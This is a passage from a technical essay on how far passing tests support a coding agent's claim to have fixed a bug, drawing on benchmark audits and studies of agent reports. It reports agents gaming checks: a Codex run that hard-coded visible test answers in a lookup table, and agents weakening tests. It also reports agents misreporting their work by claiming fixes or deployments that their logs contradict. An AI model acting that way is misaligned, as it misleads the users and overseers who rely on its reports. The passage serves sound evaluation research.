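Ma and colleagues also tried to refute the patches that had passed every hidden test in the unaided setting. A language model wrote new tests, and a test counted only if the agent's patch failed it and the official fix passed. The success rate across all 500 issues fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, because the new tests refuted 134 of the 425 passing patches (31.5%). The paper mistakenly describes the drop of 26.8 percentage points as a percentage of the passing patches. One sentence in the appendix describes this audit as not yet run, which conflicts with the main results and with the appendix's own list of completed experiments.

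On SWE-bench Pro, the audit lowered the success rate from 61.2% to 17.4%, rejecting more than seven in ten of the patches that had passed. Some of the rejected patches may be defensible, because the official fix isn't always the only acceptable one. But the audit discarded tests of behaviour that the task didn't require, and studies that strengthen existing test suites also find wrong patches that had passed.

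### Support as a matter of probability

Most agents' logs contain no proof, so a claim to have fixed a bug is usually undetermined unless the log contradicts it. But some undetermined claims are much more probable than others. A log *supports* a claim if it makes the claim more probable than it was before, without excluding that it is false. In symbols, L supports C if P(C | L, B) is greater than P(C | B), where P(C | L, B) is the probability of C given the log and the assumptions. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For a patch that passes its reproduction test,

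P(correct | pass) = P(pass | correct) × P(correct) / [P(pass | correct) × P(correct) + P(pass | wrong) × P(wrong)]

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that 70% of an agent's patches for bugs of this sort are correct, so that P(correct) is 0.7 before anyone looks at the test. A correct patch passes with probability 0.98, since tests occasionally fail for unrelated reasons. A wrong patch passes with probability 0.3. After a pass, the probability that the patch is correct is

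0.98 × 0.7 / (0.98 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.686 / 0.776 ≈ 0.88

Now suppose that someone weakened the test, so that a wrong patch passes with probability 0.95. The result is then

0.98 × 0.7 / (0.98 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.686 / 0.971 ≈ 0.71

The log entry for the test run could be identical in both cases, but it raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.88 in the first and barely changes it in the second. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two passing probabilities, about 3.3 for the original test and 1.03 for the weakened one. A test that every patch passes, right or wrong, has a ratio of 1 and provides no support. So the 211 tests that already passed in entry 1 of the leap-day log add little to the case that the crash is gone, although they help show that nothing else broke.

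The audit by Ma and colleagues allows a rough estimate from real data. The estimate counts 209 patches as wrong (75 that failed the hidden tests and 134 that passed but were judged wrong in the audit) and the other 291 as correct. A wrong patch therefore passed with probability 0.64, and a pass raised the probability that a patch was correct from 0.58 to 0.68. The increase is small for a full set of hidden tests, but in the median issue only one of those tests targets the bug itself. Any errors in the audit also affect the estimate. If some of the 134 patches were acceptable, a pass was better evidence than estimated here.

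A failed test usually changes the probability much more. With the first set of invented numbers, a correct patch fails with probability 0.02 and a wrong one with 0.7, so a failure lowers the probability that the patch is correct from 0.7 to about 0.06. It stays above zero only because the test might have failed for an unrelated reason. If B includes the assumption that this never happens, a failure on the delivered version contradicts the claim.

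### Evidence against a claim and evidence against the link

Pollock calls reasoning *defeasible* if new information can force someone to give up its conclusion without giving up any of its premises. A person who has seen only white swans may reasonably conclude that all swans are white. If they then see a black swan, they have to drop the conclusion, but every swan they saw earlier was still white. The inference from a passing test to a fix is also defeasible, because if the bug comes back, it is still true that the test passed.

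Pollock calls such new information a *defeater* and distinguishes two kinds. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. The black swan is one, and so is the statement by Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If a reliable friend, Simon, says that Herbert is incompetent, Herbert's statement becomes weak evidence. But Simon has given no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert may have been right by accident.

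For the leap-day fix, a crash on 29 February 2000 would be a rebutting defeater, while discovering that the agent had weakened the test in entry 4 would be an undercutting one. That discovery would lower the probability from 0.88 to about 0.71, close to its value before the test run. It would not show that the bug remains, because the patch might still be correct. The claim "fixed" would be undetermined, and only a failure on the delivered version could contradict it. Finding such an edit might also make a reader trust the agent less and lower the initial 0.7, but that would be a separate inference.

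Undercutting defeaters also affect inferences across time. Pollock imagines someone who looks at one clock tower and then another and reports that the clocks agree. They couldn't look at both at once, so they assume the first clock didn't change much while they turned their head. Likewise, a reader who takes a test result as evidence about the delivered version assumes the code didn't change in a way that matters after the test, and the edit in entry 6 undercuts that assumption.

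This gap is difficult to close with better records. Ghosh tested PCM on 712 false messages between agents, and the protocol accepted 10 of them. In all 10, the sender cited a test run that had passed, but the code had changed afterwards and the tests then failed. The receiver had proof of the earlier pass but no evidence of what came later.

A defeater can itself be defeated. If Simon turned out to be lying about Herbert, Herbert's statement would count as evidence again. Similarly, if the original assertion in `test_dates.py` expected the wrong date and entry 4 only corrected it, the pass in entry 5 would be good evidence about the parser as it stood then.

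## What a passing test run shows about a fix

Imagine a cleaner version of the leap-day log, in which the agent never touches `test_dates.py` and makes no edit after its last test run. Entry 5 then records 212 unaltered tests passing on the delivered version, with exit code 0. To get from that exit code to "fixed", a reader has to accept five things:

1. The test runner found the tests and ran them.
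2. The tests executed the code that the agent changed.
3. If that code had produced a wrong result, an assertion would have failed.
4. The results that the assertions require are the right ones.
5. The cases in the tests stand for all the other cases that the bug report covers.

Any of these can be false while the exit code stays at 0.

### Whether the tests ran

Skipping a test normally leaves the exit code at 0, because a test that never ran can't fail. Suppose the runner skips the leap-day test when an optional calendar library is missing, and the agent's machine doesn't have that library. The runner reports 211 passes and one skipped test, and returns 0. The shell can also hide a failure. To shorten a long output, an agent may send it through `tail`, which prints only the last few lines. By default the shell then returns `tail`'s exit code, which is 0 even if half the tests failed.

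The number of tests in the output is a better guide. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counts an agent's test command as passing only if, when rerun on the final patch, it passes twice in a row with the same nonzero number of tests. Of 6,724 patches that had solved their benchmark tasks, 3,777 had no standalone test command to rerun, so a log without a usable test run isn't a sign that the fix failed.

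On a benchmark, another program converts the test runner's output into a verdict. Wu and colleagues cite an audit, UTBoost, in which repairs to that program alone changed the verdicts on 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified, two sets that share some tasks. They also describe early experiments on repairing the interpreter for the programming language PHP. The patched interpreter helped produce the verdicts on its own tests, so a bad patch could corrupt them.

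### Reaching the changed code

*Coverage* is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. For *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) collected 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents (4,350 in Python and 532 in Java). They obtained coverage results for 1,664 of the Python ones and 213 of the Java ones, all of which had been merged. To measure what the existing tests covered, they removed any test changes the agent had made and ran the project's whole suite. In 1,079 of the 1,664 Python pull requests (64.8%), the existing tests executed none of the changed lines. Existing tests executed 27.0% of all changed lines in Python and 61.5% in Java.

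Python usually runs a file's import lines when it loads the file, yet tests did not run 58.4% of the import lines that agents had added. In many cases, the test run probably never loaded the changed file, so the tests would pass even if that file had a syntax error.

These figures overstate the problem for bug fixes, because many of the pull requests add features that existing tests could not have been written to check. Dipongkor and colleagues found that in Python bug fixes that changed both code and tests, existing tests covered 36.4% of the changed lines on average, twice the share for new features. The agents' own tests raised that average only to 42.9%, and only 25 of the 141 fixes gained any coverage from them. Across all types of Python change, when the agents' tests added no coverage, the agents had usually written new tests, but those tests exercised other code. Error handling was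 among the least tested code. In Python, tests missed 81% of the added lines in blocks that catch exceptions, which is where the quickest repair of the leap-day crash would go.

Even without a coverage report, the leap-day log has good evidence that the agent's edits affected the reproduction test. The test failed in entry 1 and passed in entry 5. If the edits were the only change between those runs, and the test always gives the same result on the same code, then the edits must have changed the result. The other 211 tests passed both times, so the log doesn't show whether they ran any of the new code.

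Running relevant tests makes a pass somewhat more trustworthy. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs by agents using the model Qwen3.6-27B. It took each patch as it stood when one of the agent's own test runs first passed, and checked it with *held-out tests*, which the agent could not see or run while it worked. In 52% of the runs, the agent had run the file or module that the held-out tests belong to. Of those patches, 72% passed the held-out tests, and the other 28% were wrong by the benchmark's standard. When the agent had run other tests from the project, or only a script of its own, 60% passed. About a fifth of the runs could not be classified.

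### Noticing a wrong result

A test can execute faulty code and still pass. Testing researchers break the path from a fault to a failing test into four stages, which *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) traces through earlier work. The test has to reach the fault, the fault has to put the program into a wrong state, the wrong state has to spread to the output, and an assertion has to reveal it. Suppose the leap-day test calls `parse("2024-02-29")` and asserts only that the result is a date. The test fails while the parser crashes and passes once the agent has stopped the crash, even if the parser now returns 1 March.

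Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often this last stage fails. They had five language models solve short programming tasks and kept the faulty solutions. For each task and model, they selected the fault that was hardest to expose, 6,066 in all. They then had a language model generate tests, and assembled small suites that executed as many lines as the full set of generated tests. A test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program's output differ from the correct program's. It *detects* the fault if its assertion also fails on that output. The suites triggered 32.9% of the faults and detected 1% to 2%, so for more than nine in ten of the triggered faults, the assertions passed despite the wrong output.

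The likely reason is that a language model writing tests for existing code tends to assume the code's behavior is correct. When Hamidi and colleagues hid the code and had the model write assertions from the task description alone, fault detection improved by about 6.6 percentage points on average. They chose hard faults in small functions, so the detection rates don't apply to a mature project's test suite. The rates are more relevant to an agent that finishes a patch and then writes tests for it.

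### Whether the test requires the right result

A test's *oracle*, which determines the correct result, can be an assertion, a reference program to compare output against, or a person's judgement. In the leap-day suite, it is the expected date in each assertion, which a developer wrote. Suppose that developer believed that no year ending in 00 is a leap year, and added a test requiring the parser to reject 29 February 2000. A parser with the right leap-year rule would fail this test, while the incomplete parser that handles 2024 but not 2000 would pass all 212 tests.

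Real test suites contain mistakes of this kind. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) uses models from two families as judges to audit SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. In three tasks, both families found regression tests that required the old behaviour and rejected patches that had passed every reproduction test. Wu and colleagues point out that tools that generate assertions by recording a program's current output carry the same risk, because on a buggy program they record the buggy output as correct.

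An oracle can also be too strict, so a failed test doesn't always mean that the agent's fix is wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark with larger changes. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task under a researcher's supervision and classed 200 as broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so working solutions failed. Others checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

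### When passing tests would be enough

Even if the tests ran, reached the new code and required the right results, passing for 29 February 2024 doesn't show that the fix works for every other leap day. *Toward a theory of test data selection* (John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, 1975) proves that a properly chosen set of passing tests demonstrates that a program has no errors, contrary to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 claim that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

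The theorem depends on two properties of the rule by which someone chooses the tests. "Include at least one leap day" is such a rule, and many different test sets satisfy it. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, define the properties roughly as follows:

- A rule is *reliable* if all the test sets that satisfy it agree, so that the program passes either all of them or none.
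- A rule is *valid* if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies the rule reveals the error.

If a rule for choosing tests is both reliable and valid, a program that passes one test set satisfying the rule has no errors. If it had an error, then by validity it would fail some other test set that satisfies the rule. By reliability it would then fail all of them, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

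The incomplete parser shows how the two properties differ. It fails only on leap days in years divisible by 400, which are 24 of the 2,424 leap days up to the year 9999.

| Rule for choosing the tests | Reliable for this parser? | Valid for this parser? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the leap day of 2024 | Yes, it always passes | No, it never reveals the error |
| Test any one leap day | No, 2,400 choices pass and 24 fail | Yes, 29 February 2000 reveals the error |
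| Test all 2,424 leap days | Yes | Yes |

The leap-day suite follows the first rule. A test of one randomly chosen leap day would expose the error only about 1% of the time.

Reliability means little by itself. Zhu and colleagues cite a 1980 result by Weyuker and Ostrand that, for any given program, every rule is reliable, valid or both. If a rule isn't valid, there is some error that none of its test sets reveals. When that is the program's only error, every test set passes, which makes the rule reliable. A hundred tests can therefore pass consistently because they all miss the same error.

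Test suites rarely meet both conditions. Howden showed in 1976 that no computable rule guarantees both for programs in general. Covering the code doesn't guarantee them either. Goodenough and Gerhart gave examples in which tests of every statement, or even every path, still missed errors. The incomplete parser's leap-year rule fits on one line, and testing any leap day executes that line. To know that 2024 can stand for 2028 but not for 2000, a tester has to work out which years the program treats alike and which years the calendar treats alike. This requires reasoning about the program's text, and completing that reasoning amounts to a proof, as in the SWE-PROOF experiments.

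The theorem also assumes that someone can tell a right result from a wrong one. If the oracle (the means of judging results) is wrong, even perfectly chosen inputs can miss a bug.

### How often passing patches turn out to be wrong

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied stronger tests to 11,041 patches that had already passed SWE-bench Verified's own tests. The patches came from the benchmark's 30 highest-ranked agents. For each issue, a language model wrote more tests, using the official fix as a guide. Some covered relevant lines that no test had yet executed. Others were meant to catch subtly wrong patches that a model had written on purpose to get past the existing tests, an idea borrowed from mutation testing. The stronger suites rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

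One issue was a request for Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, a named setting that can hold only text. The benchmark's test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 of the agent's patches passed even though they didn't convert the password to text. These patches failed when the password was stored as a number. It is debatable whether the issue covered numeric passwords, but Django's own fix converts them.

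Covering more of the code contributed little to the result. The first batch of new tests rejected at least one passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had executed raised that number only to 198, while adding tests against the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. When Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand, they attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

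Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks in which a test required some peculiarity of the official fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the figure of 2,184. Excluding the 53 tasks gives a safer, lower figure of 1,683, or 15.2% of the passing patches, though this still relies on the official fix to define correct behavior.

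PatchDiff, an audit that Wu and colleagues discuss, gives a clearer idea of how far passing tests can be trusted. It examined 877 patches, produced by three systems, that had passed the tests SWE-bench Verified selects for each issue. Running all of the developers' tests exposed 68 failures. Generated tests then found 260 patches that behaved differently from the official fix, and 215 of those had passed every developer test. These differences don't necessarily make the patches wrong. The auditors studied 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* similarly classes 172 of its own patches as undetermined because nobody had run a test that made them fail, although both families of judges considered them incorrect.

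None of these rejections shows that an agent misreported its tests. A failed held-out test is evidence against the claim "Fixed the leap-day bug", provided the bug report asks for what the test requires, but not against the claim "All 212 tests pass". In *Done, But Still Working*, among runs with one simple harness that passed one of the agent's own tests, 25% to 34% did so with a patch that failed the held-out tests. Those agents could truthfully have reported a passing test.

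### Tests that the agent can see

An agent can keep editing until the visible tests pass, and some of those edits will satisfy the tests without fixing the bug. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 449 repair tasks, language models revised their patches in response to generated tests. Before the revisions, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the generated tests, and 50 of those failed the held-out tests. Afterwards, 251 passed and 64 of those failed. The number of passing patches therefore rose by 22, and the number of those that were wrong rose by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13. Both models are old, and another way of revising might do better, but these results are a reason to give less weight to a pass on the tenth run of a visible test than to a pass on the first run of a test the agent hasn't seen.

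The gap can be far larger when agents write whole programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 such jobs, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature each. The held-out tests combined the same features, and according to the researchers they required nothing that the written specification didn't already demand. With s_val as the pass rate on the visible tests and s_test as the rate on the held-out ones, the benchmark measures the gap

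Δ = s_val − s_test

Nearly all agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely. The worst tenth of the gaps between visible and held-out results grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In one run, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever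 version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

Deliberate shortcuts like this were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database program grouped rows and joined tables correctly in isolation, and it passed every visible test. It passed only 35% of the held-out tests because the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out results "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. That label seems too strong for the database program, which looks like ordinary incomplete work. In the log, though, both cases end in much the same way, with a run of passing tests.

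Showing agents more tests helped on some jobs but not others. When agents could see tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database job but grew by 25 points on the compiler job. The agents wrote these programs from scratch, but a small repair in a mature project leaves much less room for such gaps. Such a repair can still contain a small version of the lookup table, such as a parser with a special case for 29 February 2024.

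### Patches that maintainers would not merge

In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests for issues in SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each patch. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would have declined to merge about half of those.

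That estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. The rate for agents is relative to that baseline.

The half of passing patches that the maintainers rejected may include some that fixed the bug, because maintainers could reject a patch for breaking other code or falling short of the project's style or quality standards, as well as for failing to solve the problem. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after a review. The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the proportion may be quite different for current agents. The reviews do show that a merge decision depends on things that no test in the suite checks.

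### A profile for test evidence

Wu and colleagues propose that anyone who judges a patch by its tests should record five aspects of the evidence, and they used them to compare 33 earlier studies. The table records these five aspects for the cleaner version of the leap-day log.

| Aspect | What to record | The leap-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Where the tests came from, and what the agent saw of them or their results | The tests existed beforehand, and the agent could read and rerun all of them |
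| Behavioural scope | Which inputs and behaviours the tests sample | One leap day, plus 211 tests of other behaviour |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Who or what set the expected results, and whether the patch's author had a hand in it | A developer's assertions, independent of the agent |
| Execution integrity | Software versions, which tests ran, skips, errors and repeated runs | 212 passes in a single run, with exit code 0 |
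| Label adjudication | Who decided that the results amount to a correct fix, and how they treated doubtful cases | Only the agent, in its report |

The profile covers most of the five steps from exit code to fix. Execution integrity concerns whether the tests ran, behavioural scope concerns what they reached and how far that generalises, and the oracle has its own entry. The profile also includes exposure, which the steps leave out. Wu and colleagues treat a test as visible if its verdicts guided the choice of patch, even if its code is secret, because an agent can work towards a test it has never read. They also distinguish two kinds of independence, since a test that the same model wrote in a separate session may be new to the agent but still be based on the same misreading of the bug report.

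The profile describes the evidence but doesn't score it, and nobody has yet checked whether two people would fill it in the same way. Its main use is to prevent strong evidence of one kind from hiding a lack of another. For example, running the leap-day suite ten more times would strengthen the evidence of execution integrity, but the behavioural scope would still be one leap day.

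## Genuine results from the wrong version, place or conditions

The cleaner log in the last section left out entry 6 of the original, in which the agent edited `dates.py` again after its last test run. The 212 passes are genuine, but they came from a version of the parser that the user never received.

How much an edit made after the tests passed matters depends on what it changed. If entry 6 only corrected the spelling in a comment, the parser works as before and the passes are still valid. If it changed the leap-year rule, the passes apply only to the earlier version of the code. The log contains the changed lines, so a reader can sometimes judge which kind of edit it was. Running the suite again would have been quicker and safer, but the agent didn't do it.

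### Object, version and conditions

A result is evidence about a claim only if it concerns the same object, version and conditions as the claim. The *object* is the thing in question, such as a function, a web page, a branch or a running server, and the *version* is its exact state. The *conditions* are everything else that can affect the result: the input, the machine, the installed libraries, and whether the test used the real surrounding software or a stand-in. For "Fixed the leap-day bug", the object is the date parser, the version is the commit from entry 7, and the conditions are those in which the user will run the parser.

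Two situations count as the same if no difference between them could change the result. Anyone who relies on a result despite a known difference therefore needs a reason to think that difference couldn't change it. Without one, the difference is an undercutting defeater, which means the result is still true but no longer supports the claim.

Gao writes a piece of evidence as a list of five items, (h, c, p, o, w):

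- h is a fingerprint of the source code, a short value that a program computes from the text and that changes when the text does.
- c is the check that ran.
- p is the phase that the run reached, such as start-up or the body of the test.
- o is the operation that the check exercised.
- w is the observation that counts as evidence.

For the reproduction test in entry 5, h is the fingerprint of the code after entry 4, o is parsing 29 February 2024, and w is a correct date. The commit from entry 7 has a different fingerprint, so a program could detect the mismatch without understanding the code. The list has no item for the machine or its libraries, so a reader has to note those separately.

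### Unfaithful claims in real sessions

Yang and colleagues studied how reports go wrong in practice, using episodes of developer objections that Tang and colleagues had collected. A language model had picked out these episodes and quoted evidence for each. A second pass removed almost half because the quotations didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. Agents had misreported their work in 26.66% of the episodes from command-line sessions and 20.36% of those from code editors.

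Yang and colleagues took 1,221 annotations of such misreports and kept a case only if the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They didn't rely on the admission alone, because an agent may also apologise for something it got right. They compared 395 claims with the logs and could establish what was wrong with 339 of them. The logs were too incomplete to settle the other 56. Two researchers sorted the claims independently into eleven subtypes, with an average agreement of 0.757 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The subtypes form four categories:

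| Category | Share of 339 claims | What the agent got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Claimed more completeness, correct behaviour or working functions than the log establishes |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Gave a wrong number, action or test verdict |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Stated an unproven cause as fact, or a false rule about how the software works |
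| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Credited real information, work or results to the wrong source, object or version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

In a typical overstatement, a user's database was missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before anything used them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine split its database commands into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the added calls created no tables.

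In 25 of the 339 claims, the agent credited real work or results to the wrong object or version. Mismatched conditions were more common, but they are classified as overstated success. In 71 claims, the agent promised behaviour under a condition that its code didn't handle, and in 56 it treated an edit or a limited check as proof of a further effect.

These proportions depend on what users notice. Users will usually notice a fix that fails on the next attempt, but a health check on yesterday's version looks like any other health check, so version mismatches may be more common than the sample suggests. The sample also excludes every dispute in which the agent stood by its claim.

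Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions, so its results don't depend on complaints. They took at most one report from each session, which gave 435 usable reports. Of these, 162 (37.24%) had a false or unsupported claim, and 100 of the 162 had more than one. A claim counted as false or unsupported only if there was evidence against it or the agent had asserted something identifiable that went beyond the log. The absence of a test wasn't enough.

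That figure rests on labels that one researcher assigned and another verified, which is a weaker check than two independent readings. Claims that nobody could resolve didn't count as errors, so the true share may be higher. Sessions whose code the developer abandoned may have left no public log. The sample included one report per session, so a report from a long session was less likely to be selected than one from a short session. Yang and colleagues describe the figure as a fact about their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They also used the taxonomy to build an automatic detector, FaithDetector.

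In the cases with a known end, correcting an error took a median of three further user turns and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent activity. A few cases took far longer, which raised the averages to 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes. These times include waiting and don't measure the user's own effort.

### Results from another version

In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production, the live system that customers use, was "deployed and healthy". The deployment tool had returned a healthy result, but it was for an older commit. Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started. Comparing the commit in the health result with the one the agent had pushed would have exposed the mistake.

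In another case, an agent pushed a repair to a project's release process and told the user that it was "already on that PR". Someone had merged the pull request more than an hour before the agent created the repair. A merge includes only the commits on the branch at that moment, so the repair was on the branch but not in the merged code. Someone who trusted the agent's report could have published a release without the repair.

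Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, found the same problem when coding agents wrote larger programs. In their benchmark, a coding agent builds or improves another agent, such as one that translates scientific papers, and the result is tested on cases that the coding agent hasn't seen. Five models each attempted the ten tasks that start from an empty folder, and 42 of the 50 runs ended with a final report. Wang and colleagues compared these reports with the logs, the delivered files and the feedback that the agents had received. In six reports, the agent made claims of completion that these records contradicted. In four of the six, the agent vouched for code, or for a path through the code, that had never run in its final form.

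One of those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program that repairs bugs in code repositories. The agent reported that the final version of the main file produced the required output for both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. As in entry 6, the agent made its last edit after its last test.

The delivered version can also be older than the work the report describes. In a second group of tasks, the coding agent improves a working agent over several rounds, and the benchmark delivers the version from the round with the highest practice score. One run with GPT-5.5 scored 40 in round 3 and lower in later rounds, so the benchmark delivered the round 3 version. The final report listed improvements to the program's input and output handling that the agent had made in round 4. In the delivered version, the file containing that code was identical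 to the one the agent had started with. The agent had made these improvements and did not choose which version was delivered, but a reader of the report would still have been wrong about what they had received.

Across both groups, the records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that asserted completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The comparison slightly favours the reports that admitted problems, because an agent that admits failure makes fewer claims that could be contradicted. But nine is a conservative count. A report about the practice cases wasn't counted as contradicted if the program failed the unseen cases, even if the user would have found the program useless.

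### Results from another place

Tests can pass on the right code even when the agent pushes that code to the wrong place. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent was working on a pull request from an outside contributor. Contributors often keep their changes in a *fork*, their own copy of the repository, and the pull request tracks a branch there. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, and the pull request didn't track that branch.

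The user noticed that the pull request still had conflicts. The agent then pushed to a branch with the expected name, again in the main repository, and nothing changed. It found the contributor's fork only later and pushed the merge commit there. A final check showed that the pull request pointed to that commit and could be merged cleanly.

The 225 passes were good evidence that the merged code worked, but they didn't show where that code was. The successful push didn't show this either, because a push can succeed on any branch the agent has permission to change. The same applies to entry 7 of the leap-day log. A commit on the shared server reaches the user only if it is on the branch the user merges or runs.

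The wrong place can also be inside the program. One program had a card for choosing a language model, which showed the reason for an error only in a tooltip. The user asked an agent to display the reason on the card itself. The agent edited a similar-looking list on the settings page and reported that the reason would appear on the card. A separate file drew the card, and the agent hadn't edited it. In another case, an agent replaced a text box with a dropdown menu in one form, built the program successfully and reported that all the changes were in place. Other controls on the same page for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. Yang and colleagues class the first case as misattributed evidence and the second as overstated completeness, because the form was part of what the user had asked for. A successful build doesn't reveal either mistake, because the untouched code still compiles.

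### Results under other conditions

A plugin for the coding agent OpenCode hung when the program started. The agent working on the plugin rebuilt it and ran a start-up test, which finished in 19 milliseconds. It then reported that the plugin "should start normally". The user immediately tried starting OpenCode, and it hung again.

The test used a *mock* client, a stand-in that imitates another piece of software by returning prepared answers. Developers often use mocks to make tests fast and to run one component without the rest. The 19-millisecond result showed that the plugin could initialise on its own. But the user had complained about starting the plugin inside OpenCode, and the test never contacted OpenCode's real services. If contacting those services caused the hang, the test could not have reproduced it.

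Mocks can make a test pass even when the code hasn't changed. Gao searched 2,283 benchmark submissions for scripts that tested a stand-in instead of the real code, and examined five in detail. All five scripts passed with the agent's patch, with the official fix and with the original buggy code. Checks of the real behaviour passed only with the official fix. Two of the agents submitted after their scripts passed, and the other three ran out of budget. One script, for a bug in the order in which Django returns database records, imported the real Django and ran some of its database code. But a mock supplied the records directly, so the code that builds the sorting instruction never ran. A log can therefore show a test using the real Django even though the test never ran the relevant code.

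A real edit can also have no effect in the conditions that matter to the user. Yang and colleagues describe a service that returned only 100 security findings per search by default. The agent raised the default to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the web page to see every serious finding. But the page explicitly requested 100 results each time, so the new default didn't affect it. A test that called the service without specifying a number would have confirmed the new default without checking what the page displayed.

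Sometimes the condition is a particular state of the data. One agent had to make sure that a database table had the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) whether the software had newly created, rebuilt or recovered it. Two tests of this passed, and the agent reported that all the tasks were complete. But if the table already had a key made of several columns, the code stopped before the step that adds the indexes. A table with such a key would therefore never get any indexes it was missing.

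### Checks that miss the claimed operation

Even on the right version in the right place, a check may pass because of an operation other than the one it is meant to test. This happened with the Django patch that left `flush` broken but passed the test for it. Gao traced the source of each flush without changing the test or the patch. With the bad patch, the writes before and after the call to `flush` caused two flushes, and the call itself caused none.

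Gao had predicted one flush in the trace of the correct fixes but found two. One came from the explicit call. Further experiments suggested that the other came from clean-up, because Python flushes a stream when it disposes of the object. To confirm this, Gao removed the explicit call from the test and stopped the writes from going through the patched class. The assertion still passed on the correct fixes, but it failed when Gao kept the object alive so that no clean-up occurred. The project's own assertion could therefore pass even if the test never called the operation the bug report was about.

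A check may also stop before it reaches the operation it is meant to test. In a task about Django's function for running commands, the model Devstral used a name in the function without importing it. Django's test runner uses the same function to start up, so both requested checks crashed before running any tests. The agent reported a fix anyway. In three runs of the same task, Qwen also broke start-up but did not claim success.

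To find out what the tests would have shown, Gao let the runner start with the original function, then restored each agent's version before the tests began. All four patches failed both tests. The experiment's conditions also differ from ordinary use, where Django would start with the patch in place. Gao showed why this matters with an artificial patch that broke only start-up. It passed under the temporary replacement, although in ordinary use the tests couldn't begin. The method can therefore reveal a bug hidden by a start-up crash, but a pass doesn't show that the patch works.

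In another Django task, the selected checks tested only a related property. Django can watch a project's files and restart the server when one changes. Devstral's patch removed duplicate entries from the list of watched files and passed both selected checks, and Devstral claimed success. When Gao changed the timestamps on real files and controlled the clock, the official fix sent the two expected notifications and Devstral's patch sent none. The patch compared each new file's timestamp with the clock before recording the file, and with these timings it never recorded the file. The timings were artificial, so the result shows a real fault but not how often users would encounter it.

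Language models can overlook these limits even when they read the test records correctly. Gao gave two models stored results from 16 checks and asked for a verdict, the relevant facts and how far the result applied. All 122 verdicts they returned were correct. But 16 of the answers contained false facts, and another 11 had correct facts but claimed more than the records supported. A model that has read the log can therefore report a pass correctly and still claim more than the test showed.

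Gao's cases show how a check can miss its target, but they don't measure how often this happens. Gao chose tasks where checks seemed likely to miss in these ways, mostly used two fairly small models, and designed many of the follow-up tests after seeing the patches. In several tasks, the project's wider test suite would have caught the fault without any special tracing.

### Misleading summaries and exit codes

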